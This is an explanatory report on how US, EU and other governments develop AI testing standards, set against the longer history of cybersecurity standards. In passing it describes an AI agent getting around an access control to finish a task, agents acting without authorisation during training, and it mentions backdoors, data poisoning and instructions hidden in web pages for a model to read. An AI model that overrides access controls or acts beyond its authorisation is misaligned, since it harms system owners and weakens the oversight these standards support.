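# Government standards for AI safety testing and how they compare with cybersecurity standards

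## What testing standards are and who writes them

A testing standard for artificial intelligence (AI) is a published document that sets out how to run, score and report a test of an AI model, so that different testers get comparable results. Governments began serious work on the subject in 2023, when the United Kingdom and the United States founded the first public institutes for testing advanced AI. Most of the documents are still drafts. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement, invited comments on one of them until March 2026. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

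Testing standards for computer security are much more developed than those for AI. The US Department of Defense published criteria for rating the security of computer systems in the 1980s, and the field has since added written test procedures, specialised laboratories, certificates and rules for reporting flaws. Governments that want to test AI have borrowed much of this.

Suppose two laboratories give the same model the same hundred hacking exercises. One allows a single attempt at each exercise and no tools. The other allows ten attempts and lets the model run commands on a computer, so it will probably report a much higher score. A standard would fix the number of attempts, the tools, the time allowed and what counts as success, or at least require both laboratories to report them. Somebody would still have to decide how high a score is too dangerous, and that decision is partly political.

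In a report on how to judge whether AI standards are effective, NIST lists testing among the areas that urgently need standards, along with terminology, risk management, security and privacy. The standards are meant to promote innovation and competition, limit harm and earn public trust. These goals can conflict, since a demanding test may limit harm but also keep small companies out of the market.

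### Guidelines, standards, certificates and rules

People often call all of these documents "standards", but they differ in how much force they have.

A guideline is advice, and nobody checks whether a company follows it. NIST's draft on benchmarks and its draft "TEVV-Athlon" framework are both guidelines (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body that coordinates US standards work, describes the framework in *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) as a four-stage method for organisations to build their own tests. Two organisations could follow that method faithfully and build different tests, so it may improve each one's testing without making their scores comparable.

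A voluntary standard usually comes from a formal process in which a committee drafts a text, its members comment and vote, and the committee revises it. ISO/IEC 27001, on managing information security, is a well-known example, and ISO/IEC 42001 is its counterpart for AI. Companies can generally ignore a voluntary standard, though customers may require it in contracts.

In a certification scheme, an outside auditor or laboratory examines a product or an organisation against a standard and issues a certificate if it complies. Certification is one form of conformity assessment, which covers any procedure for showing that something meets a standard, including a company's own declaration. Accreditation is formal recognition that a laboratory or auditor is competent. A certificate covers only what the standard covers. For example, a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has shown an auditor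 how it manages AI risks, but a buyer learns little from it about what the company's models can do.

A binding rule is a law or regulation backed by penalties. Lawmakers often leave the technical detail to a standard. In the European Union, a company that follows a harmonised standard (one that the European Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal) is legally presumed to comply with the law. Governments can also require the products they buy to meet a standard. US federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive data must use modules that have passed tests against a NIST standard, FIPS 140. A vendor may skip the tests, but then agencies can't use its modules for this purpose. The force of an AI testing document therefore depends on the laws and contracts that refer to it as well as the document itself.

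### Kinds of test

An evaluation is any structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Most of the debate over standards is about three types of evaluation.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions, programming jobs or practice break-ins, with a scoring rule. A computer usually runs it automatically. Benchmarks are the easiest type of test to standardise because they take little effort to repeat.

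In red teaming, people or other AI systems act as attackers or determined misusers and try to make the model do something it should not. The term comes from military exercises and was used in computer security long before it was used in AI. The result depends heavily on the team's skill and how much time it has. If a team finds nothing, the model may be robust, or the team may not have looked in the right place.

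An uplift study measures how much better people do a task with a model than without it. The tester might randomly divide volunteers into two groups, give both groups a laboratory problem and internet access, give only one group the model, and compare the results. Governments worry that a model would help someone do harm, and an uplift study tests this more directly than a benchmark does, but it is slow and needs many participants. In November 2026 NIST opened a draft on such studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment until the following February. "SI" is short for "super intelligence", the US government's new name for AI.

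### Safety and security

People usually distinguish safety from security by where the harm comes from. Safety concerns harm that a system causes, such as when a medical chatbot recommends the wrong dose or an AI agent deletes a database while tidying it up. Security concerns harm that someone does to a system or through it. For example, a thief might copy a model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves), an attacker might hide instructions in a web page that the model will read, or a fraudster might use the model to write fake invoices.

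A safety tester can sample ordinary use to estimate how often a system fails, and one failure in 100,000 requests may be tolerable. But a security tester has to assume that an attacker will search for a request that causes a failure and then send it repeatedly.

AI safety and cybersecurity are hard to separate when models can find and exploit software flaws. A company's engineers can use such a model to find and fix holes in their own code, but an attacker can use it to find the same holes and break in. Both uses require largely the same skill, so a high score on a test of it indicates both usefulness for defense and a risk of misuse. A model may also break in without being asked. An agent told to finish a task may get around an access control because that is the quickest route. This looks like a safety failure because there is no human attacker, but the system's owner has still suffered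 an intrusion that security staff have to clean up. The US government now selects models for testing based on their cyber capabilities, under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

"Cybersecurity norms" is another phrase with two meanings. Engineers use it for the accepted practices of their profession, such as installing security updates promptly or giving a software maker time to fix a flaw before publishing it. A company that ignores these practices may lose customers or a lawsuit. Diplomats use the phrase for voluntary rules on how states behave in cyberspace, and a state that ignores them faces mostly political consequences. A group of government experts at the United Nations agreed on eleven of these rules in 2015, including one that a state should not knowingly damage another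 country's critical infrastructure by cyber means. Another of the eleven overlaps with the engineers' norms, since it encourages states to support responsible reporting of software flaws.

### The bodies that write the documents

Two of the main bodies are government institutions that test models themselves. The rest are committees or associations that write standards and leave the testing to others.

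| Body | Who sits on it | Can governments direct it? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST and its AI centre, CAISSI (United States) | Federal scientists and other staff, within the Department of Commerce | Yes. The president and the commerce secretary set its priorities. |
| AI Security Institute, or UK AISI (United Kingdom) | Civil servants and technical researchers, within the science and technology department | Yes. Ministers set its remit. |
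| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the AI committee of the two main international standards organisations | Delegations from national standards bodies, with many experts from companies | No single government can, though some of the national bodies are state agencies. |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the AI committee of two European standards organisations | Delegations from Europe's national standards bodies | In part. The European Commission can request a standard and decline to cite the result, but the committee writes the text. |
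| ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute | Companies, public authorities, universities and research bodies, which join directly | In part. The Commission can send it requests too. |
| TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards | Officials, state research institutes, universities and companies | Yes. It works under the state standards administration and the internet regulator. |

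Companies have a large say in most of these bodies because they employ many of the people who know how the technology works. The United States treats this as a principle, which NIST calls the country's "private sector-led approach" to standards. It may soon go further. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that, under a White House accord with six AI developers, the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. The advantage is expertise, but the worry is that companies would be writing the tests their own products have to pass.

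### From "safety" to "super intelligence"

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when it hosted a summit on AI risks at Bletchley Park. The US government announced an institute of the same name that month and placed it inside NIST. Its initial budget was only $10 million, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an unofficial wiki. The two institutes were soon testing models together before release, according to NIST's news archive. The US government also hosted the first meeting of an international network of such institutes.

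Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026), and the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a definition for Congress. CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards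 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Technology companies generally use the single word "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities. The federal term has no such threshold and for now covers whatever US law already defined as artificial intelligence. That is roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set, which would seem to include an email spam filter. Some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.

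Usage remains mixed. NIST had retitled its main page on the subject by the day after the order. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported in December that both terms appeared on the websites of the State Department and the Department of Energy. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". This is mainly a nuisance for people reading standards, because a search for one term will miss documents that use the other. A NIST draft on "SI-driven uplift" and an international standard on AI, for example, concern the same technology.

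### How the American mission changed

Commentators disagreed somewhat in June 2025 about what Lutnick's decision meant. In an opinion piece for the Harvard Kennedy School, Carvao (2025) wrote that the commitment to standards continued but the emphasis had changed "from safety to secure innovation". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was more reassuring. In MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, it welcomed the fact that the institute's core mission had survived under a new name.

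NIST's early descriptions of the US AI Safety Institute covered a full range of AI risks, including risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. The institute's goals, published in May 2024, were to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice and support other organisations working on AI safety.

Under the current statement, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the centre is still supposed to help industry develop voluntary standards, sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate dangerous capabilities. But the statement does not use the word "safety" and no longer mentions individual rights. The evaluations are to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The centre must also be industry's main contact in the government for testing, a role closer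 to serving companies than to overseeing them.

Other additions to CAISI's mission concern foreign countries. The centre is to compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, and to look for backdoors (hidden ways in) and other covert behaviour in the adversaries' systems. As part of this work, it assessed the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 in 2026, according to NIST's news archive. Its staff are also to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by other governments.

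Nearly all of this work dates from the 2025 reorganisation, and the 2026 renaming changed it little. SSTI, an American organisation that follows science and technology policy, reported the centre's tasks in 2025, and the first few match today's almost word for word. NIST has replaced "AI" with "SI" and removed a reference to its Information Technology Laboratory.

The final task in the statement is to ensure "U.S. dominance of international SI standards". That may be hard in a committee like SC 42, where the United States can send more experts than any other country but has one vote, like every other voting member.

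## How United States agencies turn a directive into testing guidance

NIST writes most of the American guidance on testing AI, usually because the president or Congress has asked for it. It generally responds to a directive by publishing a draft, collecting public comments and then issuing a final text. A private standards body may then turn the text into a formal standard. NIST doesn't regulate AI companies, so they can ignore its guidance unless a law or a contract requires them to follow it.

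In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that gave NIST 270 days to write a companion on generative AI to its general framework for managing AI risks. NIST published the final text in July 2024, after several drafts, workshops and rounds of comment. It contains more than 200 suggested actions in twelve categories of risk, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*.

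President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is looser, recommending work to many agencies, mostly without deadlines. In response, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, with more than 400 participants, and published a report on their views that November. The report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists updating NIST's guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents among the next steps, so this work was still at an early stage sixteen months after the plan. Other directives may never lead to a public draft. For example, the government has not published the framework for testing the most capable models that followed Executive Order 14409.

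### AI 800-2, from draft to comments

NIST AI 800-2, the draft on automated benchmarks, is about halfway from directive to final guidance. CAISI released it on January 30, 2026. Six months earlier, the Action Plan had called for NIST guidelines on evaluating AI, though NIST did not tie the draft to a particular order. The draft draws on CAISI's experience of testing frontier models with American companies and on NIST's own research on measurement. It is mainly for technical staff who run tests at AI developers, companies that use AI and outside testers. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results.

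The public had 60 days to comment, until March 31. NIST asked which practices were most useful and for whom, what was missing, wrong or unclear, and which other terms the glossary should define. It also asked when benchmarks are more or less useful than other tests, and for help sorting the practices into existing and emerging ones. NIST probably would not have needed that help if it were writing down settled practice.

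People could email comments in any form, including a marked-up copy of the draft. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urged NIST to make reliability an objective of testing alongside accuracy. An AI agent that completes nine tasks out of ten may still be hard to use if nobody can predict which one it will fail.

CAISI did not plan to publish the comments, though it warned that they might become public anyway. A regulator that proposes a binding rule generally has to respond to significant comments. NIST has no such duty when it writes voluntary guidance, so outsiders may find it hard to tell who asked for a change and why NIST made it.

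AI 800-2 still appears to be a draft, because NIST's list of news from the centre included no final version in late November 2026. Other testers are already using the draft. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of government testing bodies, linked to it in a best-practice document on automated evaluations.

NIST could also publish a second draft, as it did in January 2025 with AI 800-1, its guidelines on preventing the misuse of powerful models. It gave the public another two months to comment on that draft (NIST, 2025). The newer draft on uplift studies has a 90-day comment period.

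### Zero drafts

AI 800-2 is NIST's own document and would remain so when final. For two other topics, NIST plans to write "zero drafts", early versions of standards that it will submit to a private standards body as proposals. It announced this pilot project in March 2025. The project is in line with a federal law that has, since March 1996, required agencies to use standards from private bodies instead of government-written ones where practical.

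Companies and other interested groups had told NIST that they needed AI standards quickly, and that the standards should draw on many kinds of experts who rarely sit on standards committees. These goals conflict because a larger, more varied group usually takes longer to agree. To meet both, NIST collects opinions before the formal process begins. It picks a topic, publishes a concept paper or outline, writes a draft, revises it after further comments and submits it to a standards committee. The committee then starts with a nearly complete text that outsiders have already helped to shape.

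Dunietz explains in *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, slides on a project he helps run, that NIST offered four topics and chose two of them. The chosen topics are AI testing and public documentation of AI models and datasets. NIST set aside terminology for AI systems and technical measures against the risks of AI-generated content, but may return to them.

The documentation draft is further along. NIST first narrowed its scope to models and datasets, dropping whole AI systems. In July 2026, it published a full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026). The draft offers templates that a developer can fill in, and comments were due by September 16, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026).

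The draft on testing was still only an outline at the end of that July. NIST (2025) described it as an overarching framework that would help people design suitable tests and fit with existing and future ISO/IEC standards. It will not focus on specific methods, so, like the TEVV-Athlon framework, it may not make different companies' scores comparable.

Once NIST submits a zero draft, it gives up control of the text. NIST writes in its *Extended Outline* (2025) for the documentation standard that it expects to have no more influence than a typical contributor to a national standards body, and that it does not expect to maintain its own version. The committee can rewrite the draft or decline to take it up.

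It is too early to tell whether zero drafts save time. NIST took sixteen months to go from the announcement to the first full draft, and the formal process comes after that. An ISO standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. Zero drafts will therefore save time only if they shorten the committee's work by more than the time NIST spends preparing them. Dunietz presented this as something NIST would learn from the pilot.

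### How NIST wrote the Cybersecurity Framework in a year

NIST has worked much faster on cybersecurity. On February 12, 2013, President Barack Obama signed Executive Order 13636, directing NIST to write a voluntary framework for reducing cyber risks to critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks. A preliminary version was due in 240 days and the final one in a year. NIST asked the public for information within two weeks and held five workshops between April and November. It published the preliminary version in October 2013 and version 1.0 on February 12, 2014, a year after the order.

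The deadline helped, but NIST also had a lot of existing practice to collect. The order required NIST to use voluntary standards and industry practices as far as possible, and by 2013 these included ISO/IEC 27001 and NIST's own catalogue of security controls. NIST sorted security work into five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. It divided these into more specific outcomes, such as keeping an inventory of the organisation's devices, and listed beside each outcome the parts of existing standards that explain how to achieve it. Companies did not have to agree on one standard, because NIST could list several.

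NIST also avoided the hard problem of designing a test that measures how secure a company is. The framework instead describes what a well-run security programme should achieve. A standard for evaluating AI models has to include a way to measure them.

AI testing has some of the same advantages when it overlaps with ordinary security. In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA (the government's civilian cybersecurity agency) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act without authorisation during training or testing. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) refers throughout to specific controls in the current Cybersecurity Framework. NIST has also been adapting the framework to AI. Victoria Pillitteri, a manager at NIST, said in May 2026 that she hoped to publish an AI version that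 summer, along with sets of security controls for different AI systems, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026).

Agencies have less proven practice to draw on for measuring what a model can do. Testers have many customary methods, but they often can't show that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. NIST gives the example of a mathematics benchmark, whose score shows how accurately a model answers those particular problems but is often cited as evidence of mathematical reasoning in general. NIST lists how to establish this kind of validity among the field's open problems. A few developers and government institutes also hold much of the practical experience, and they may not want to share all of it.

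NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework may be a better guide to timing than the Cybersecurity Framework. Congress ordered it in a law that took effect in January 2021, and NIST published it two years later. It covers how organisations manage risks, which is probably easier to agree on than how to test a frontier model.

### How voluntary guidance gains force

The government can set requirements for its suppliers that it doesn't set for other companies. For example, the Defense Department's contracts require suppliers that handle certain sensitive information to follow SP 800-171, a NIST publication on protecting it. The suppliers must pass the requirement on to subcontractors that handle the same information, so it also applies to companies that have no direct contract with the department.

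AI guidance could gain force in a similar way. CAISI has signed a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government. According to NIST, CAISI will support the evaluation of AI during purchasing for USAi, a GSA platform that gives agencies access to commercial models. The agreement does not by itself bind vendors, but a company that wants to sell to the government has a good reason to test its models the way the government's evaluators do.

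State laws are another source of pressure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law does not specify which standards to use, but developers must comply with their own frameworks, and California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. A developer that commits to a NIST practice in its framework therefore turns voluntary guidance into a legal duty. New York legislators amended the state's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027, to follow California's law closely.

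A Texas law in force since January 2026 refers to a NIST document by name. It gives a company accused of certain misuses of AI a defence if the company found the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's 2024 generative AI guidance or another recognised framework. Ohio passed a similar law for cybersecurity in 2018. A business there can defend itself against some data breach lawsuits by showing that its security programme reasonably follows the Cybersecurity Framework or another listed standard.

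Private contracts can have the same effect. A bank could require the supplier of a customer service chatbot to test it according to AI 800-2 and report the results. If the supplier did not, the bank could sue for breach of contract.

A standard can also matter in a negligence case, where a court asks whether a company took reasonable care. A person harmed by an AI system could cite published guidance as evidence of what a careful developer would have done, and the developer could cite the same guidance to show it was careful, but neither argument settles the case. In 1932 a federal appeals court found the owners of two tugboats liable for not equipping them with working radios, even though few owners did so at the time. AI developers probably can't rely on the absence of a finished standard as a defense either.

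All of this depends on how precisely agencies write the guidance. It is easy to check whether a company has reported how many attempts it allowed a model, but much harder to check whether it has "considered" a risk.

### Judging whether standards achieve anything

Standards bodies usually count the documents they publish, which doesn't show whether anyone benefits. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), published by NIST in January 2026, proposes a way to measure the benefits. Julia Lane, a professor emerita at New York University who works with NIST, wrote it, and it does not necessarily reflect the agency's views. The paper borrows a method that economists use to judge aid programmes and other policies. The method starts with a "theory of change", an explicit account of how a project is supposed to reach its goals. The right-hand column below applies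 it to a hypothetical standard on benchmarks.

| Stage | What it includes | Possible evidence for a benchmark standard |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Experts' time, existing research, comments from the public | Who took part and which test methods they brought |
| Activities | Drafting, meetings, building consensus | How long each stage took and what changed |
| Outputs | The published standard | The text itself |
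| Outcomes | Adoption, and the effects of using the standard | How many test reports follow it, and whether other laboratories can reproduce the results |
| Goals | Faster innovation, lower costs, trustworthy AI | Fewer failures after release, or cheaper testing |

A standards body controls the first three stages. The main outcome Lane looks for is adoption, because a standard that nobody uses can't have much effect. Adoption is hard to measure directly, so she suggests looking at purchases and downloads, citations, surveys, and whether companies' published documents are consistent with the standard. Lane warned in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards* that people who simply ask for standards will get a lot of them, but others may not adopt them.

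An evaluator also needs a counterfactual, which is an estimate of what would have happened without the standard. Suppose laboratories can reproduce 40% of one another's results before a testing standard appears, and a year later the laboratories that adopted it can reproduce 60%. If similar laboratories that did not adopt it improved from 40% to 55%, perhaps because everyone had better software, the standard's effect was 5 percentage points, not 20. If those laboratories had fallen to 30%, the effect would have been 30 points.

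Comparing laboratories that adopt a standard with those that don't can still mislead, because adoption is voluntary. The adopters may already be more careful and might have improved faster anyway. Lane recommends comparing how each group changes over time, and choosing groups that differ only because of some outside factor. Ideally, the evaluator should be independent of the people who wrote the standard and start collecting data before it comes out. The evaluator might also compare one standard with another, since companies often have several to choose from.

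For AI 800-2, an evaluator could collect the test reports that developers published before January 2026, count how many stated the number of attempts and the tools allowed, and repeat the count later. A comparison group would be harder to find, because only a few companies build frontier models and all of them can read the draft. Lane acknowledges that some evaluations will have too few cases to reach a conclusion, and that nobody has yet applied her approach to AI standards or to standards in general. Progress toward the ultimate goals may also take a long time to appear. She notes that investments in agricultural research most often took 11 to 20 years to pay off, though AI might be faster.

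### Slow drafting and fast-moving models

A common objection to this system is that the technology changes faster than people can agree on a text. The Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model on June 16, 2026, and GLM-5.3 on August 14. That 59-day gap was slightly shorter than the comment period for AI 800-2. By the time a committee has finished a standard, models may work differently or have solved the benchmarks its members had in mind. Even Lane's report was slow to appear, as NIST published the final version fourteen months after approving a draft for release in November 2024.

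In *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards*, Lane (2024) called AI standardisation a "trailing edge function" because companies can sell a technology before any standard for it exists. She saw an advantage in this for researchers, who can compare results before and after a standard arrives. But the delay doesn't help people harmed by badly tested models in the meantime.

Some guidance goes out of date slowly. A rule that testers must report how many attempts they allowed makes sense for almost any model. This is one reason to standardise procedures and reporting first, as NIST is doing. Tests of dangerous capabilities go out of date faster, because their tasks have to become harder as models improve.

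NIST can also update its documents more often. It publishes its guide to attacks on AI systems in dated editions, and the 2026 draft concentrates on AI agents, with comments due by December 18 (NIST, 2026). NIST can also offer a shared test without waiting for a standard. In July 2026 it launched a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, using common metrics and scoring supplied by NIST. The first tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety (Defense One, 2026), so the programme does not yet help much with frontier risks.

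Agencies can go faster still by writing guidance themselves, as NIST, NSA and CISA did with their incident practices. They labelled the document version 1.0 and expect new technical solutions to change the details. They can revise it without a committee's vote. But such guidance may not count as an industry consensus, which could matter under a law like California's.

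## How the European Union, the United Kingdom and China give testing standards force

American guidance on AI testing mostly gains force indirectly, through contracts and state laws. By contrast, the European Union sets general duties in law and asks private committees to supply the detail. The British government writes a voluntary code, takes it to a standards body, and may later make parts of it compulsory. In China, a government committee sets numerical tests that companies' chatbots generally have to pass before launch.

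### How a European standard gets legal force

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sets its longest list of requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps control a medical device. Companies that make these systems must test them against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. But the Act doesn't specify how many good applicants hiring software may wrongly reject, or how to count them. EU product laws have left this kind of detail to harmonised standards since 1985.

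The process starts with a formal request from the European Commission. For AI, the Commission sent one to the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, before the Act had passed. Their joint committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Seven Commission officials observe its work. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, that these officials explain what the law requires but do not vote or write any of the text.

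A finished draft goes to a public "enquiry", in which interested groups can comment and national standards bodies vote. These bodies normally vote again on the revised text. CEN and CENELEC then publish the standard, and the Commission decides whether to cite it in the EU's Official Journal.

The citation triggers the legal presumption of compliance, or "presumption of conformity". The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, and the authorities can rebut it. A company can ignore the standard and prove compliance in its own way, but this is usually more expensive and less certain. National governments and the European Parliament can object to a standard after it is cited, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

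The Commission reviews standards with a checklist that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Among other things, officials check that the tests are reproducible and that the wording leaves no room for arbitrary choices. They applied the checklist to all the AI drafts in February 2025 and found several problems, including in the level of detail of the technical requirements.

The Commission also rejected using ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard on managing AI, because it concluded that the standard and the Act define "risk" differently. ISO generally defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. For example, a biased recruitment tool may pose a small risk to its maker's business but a large one to job applicants.

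### One finished standard

JTC 21 is far behind schedule. CEN and CENELEC missed the original April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. To save time, they decided in October 2025 to skip the second vote on a draft if its enquiry went well. Any comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next version of the standard. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure.

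EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to complete the whole process. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on July 12, 2026, and it gained legal effect on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules. It gained that effect almost three years and five months after the Commission's request.

EN 18286 sets requirements for how a company organises its work. Under the Act, a quality management system must include procedures for testing an AI system before, during and after development. An auditor can therefore check whether a company has these procedures and follows them, but the standard does not specify how accurate a recruitment tool should be.

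The standards that deal more directly with AI systems are still drafts. JTC 21 sent its draft on risk management to enquiry in May 2026, according to the cover of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The draft on cybersecurity, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a technical or organisational measure deals adequately with a vulnerability. Its enquiry also began in May, more than eight months late, and publication is forecast for January 2027. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, on how AI systems should log their activity, is forecast for publication at the end of May 2027.

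Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development. Only one of the published documents, EN 18286, gives companies a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The others include a report on environmentally sustainable AI and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists.

European cybersecurity committees have worked faster than their AI counterparts. In February 2025, the European Commission asked for standards under the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. The Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* gives November 18, 2026 as the date of the first one, about 21 months later. The equivalent step for AI took almost 38 months. Much of the difference is probably because the cybersecurity committees could adapt many existing standards for industrial equipment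 and consumer devices.

### Common specifications and cybersecurity certificates

If standards are late or inadequate, the AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself. A company that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity, and one that doesn't must show that its own solution is at least as good. The Commission may use this power only if it has requested a standard and doesn't expect to cite a suitable one within a reasonable time.

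Before it had cited any AI standard, the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to use this option, even though the missed deadlines would seem to be a good reason to. It preferred to support JTC 21 and perhaps publish guidance to fill the gaps, and said it would reconsider if the finished standards turned out to be inadequate. One difficulty with using the option is that the Commission would need much of the expertise already on JTC 21.

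A company can also use a cybersecurity certificate to help show that it meets its obligations. The Act requires high-risk systems to resist attacks, including AI-specific ones such as tampering with the training data or crafting inputs that fool the model. If a system is certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme cited in the Official Journal, the authorities presume that it meets this requirement. The Cyber Resilience Act has a similar rule for products that meet its requirements.

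The presumption applies only to what the certificate covers. The EU's first certification scheme, EUCC, is for products such as chips and smart cards, and it builds on criteria much older than today's AI models. A certificate for the chip in a medical device would give a regulator little evidence about whether someone had poisoned the data behind the device's diagnoses, and it wouldn't cover accuracy or bias at all.

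### The Digital Omnibus

In early 2026, companies had only months left to comply with the high-risk rules and still had no standards to follow. The EU responded by amending the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the old deadline.

The National Law Review reports that the deadline for stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment, education and credit scoring, moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The deadline for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and toys, moved back one year to August 2, 2028.

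The Commission first proposed applying the rules once standards and other support were available. Legislators replaced this with fixed dates, which, as the law firm Paul Weiss points out, are more certain but apply whether or not the standards are ready. The Commission took three months to cite EN 18286 after its adoption. At that pace, a logging standard published at the end of May 2027 would gain legal effect around the end of August, and companies would have only three months to adjust their products to the final text.

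Businesses had complained that they could not prepare for rules without knowing the technical detail, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the same reason for the delay. Civil society groups opposed the delay because people whom an AI system turns down for a job or a loan must wait another sixteen months for the Act's protections. Both complaints arose because lawmakers set deadlines in the Act before anyone knew how long the standards would take.

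### Who writes the European standards

In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about JTC 21. It argued that large technology companies dominate the work and that the public should be able to see who the experts work for. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct tells participants not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. Even the Commission can see only which national standards body appointed each expert.

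The Commission replied that it is reasonable for companies to take an active part, because the work needs technical experts and companies are the main users of the standards. It also cited a questionnaire, launched in March 2025, in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The questionnaire is fairly weak evidence, because it relies on the experts' own answers, which outsiders cannot check.

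The public's right to read the standards is also disputed. The EU's highest court ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law. In March 2024 it ruled that an "overriding public interest" justified releasing them despite their copyright, Euronews (2024) reported. The Commission says this applies only once it has cited a standard. It won't release drafts and minutes because it considers them commercial documents of CEN and CENELEC. The public therefore gains a right to read a standard only after it is too late to influence that version.

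Some outside groups do have influence. Small Business Standards, an association for small companies, leads the working group responsible for EN 18286. The European consumer organisation ANEC, which gets an average of €1.37 million a year from the EU for its work on all kinds of standards, took part from the beginning and welcomed the result in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The European Ombudsman still asked the Commission on November 27, 2026, to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

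### Testing general-purpose models under the Code of Practice

A separate part of the AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing (red teaming). These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025.

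No harmonised standard contains such protocols. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested one, according to European Parliament Research. Developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice instead. Thirteen independent experts wrote it in about nine months, with comments from more than 1,000 participants, and published it in July 2025. A company that signs the Code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, but isn't presumed to comply, as it would be if it followed a harmonised standard.

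The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires developers to examine at least four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, loss of human control over the model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each risk, the developer chooses suitable methods, such as benchmarks, red teaming or uplift studies.

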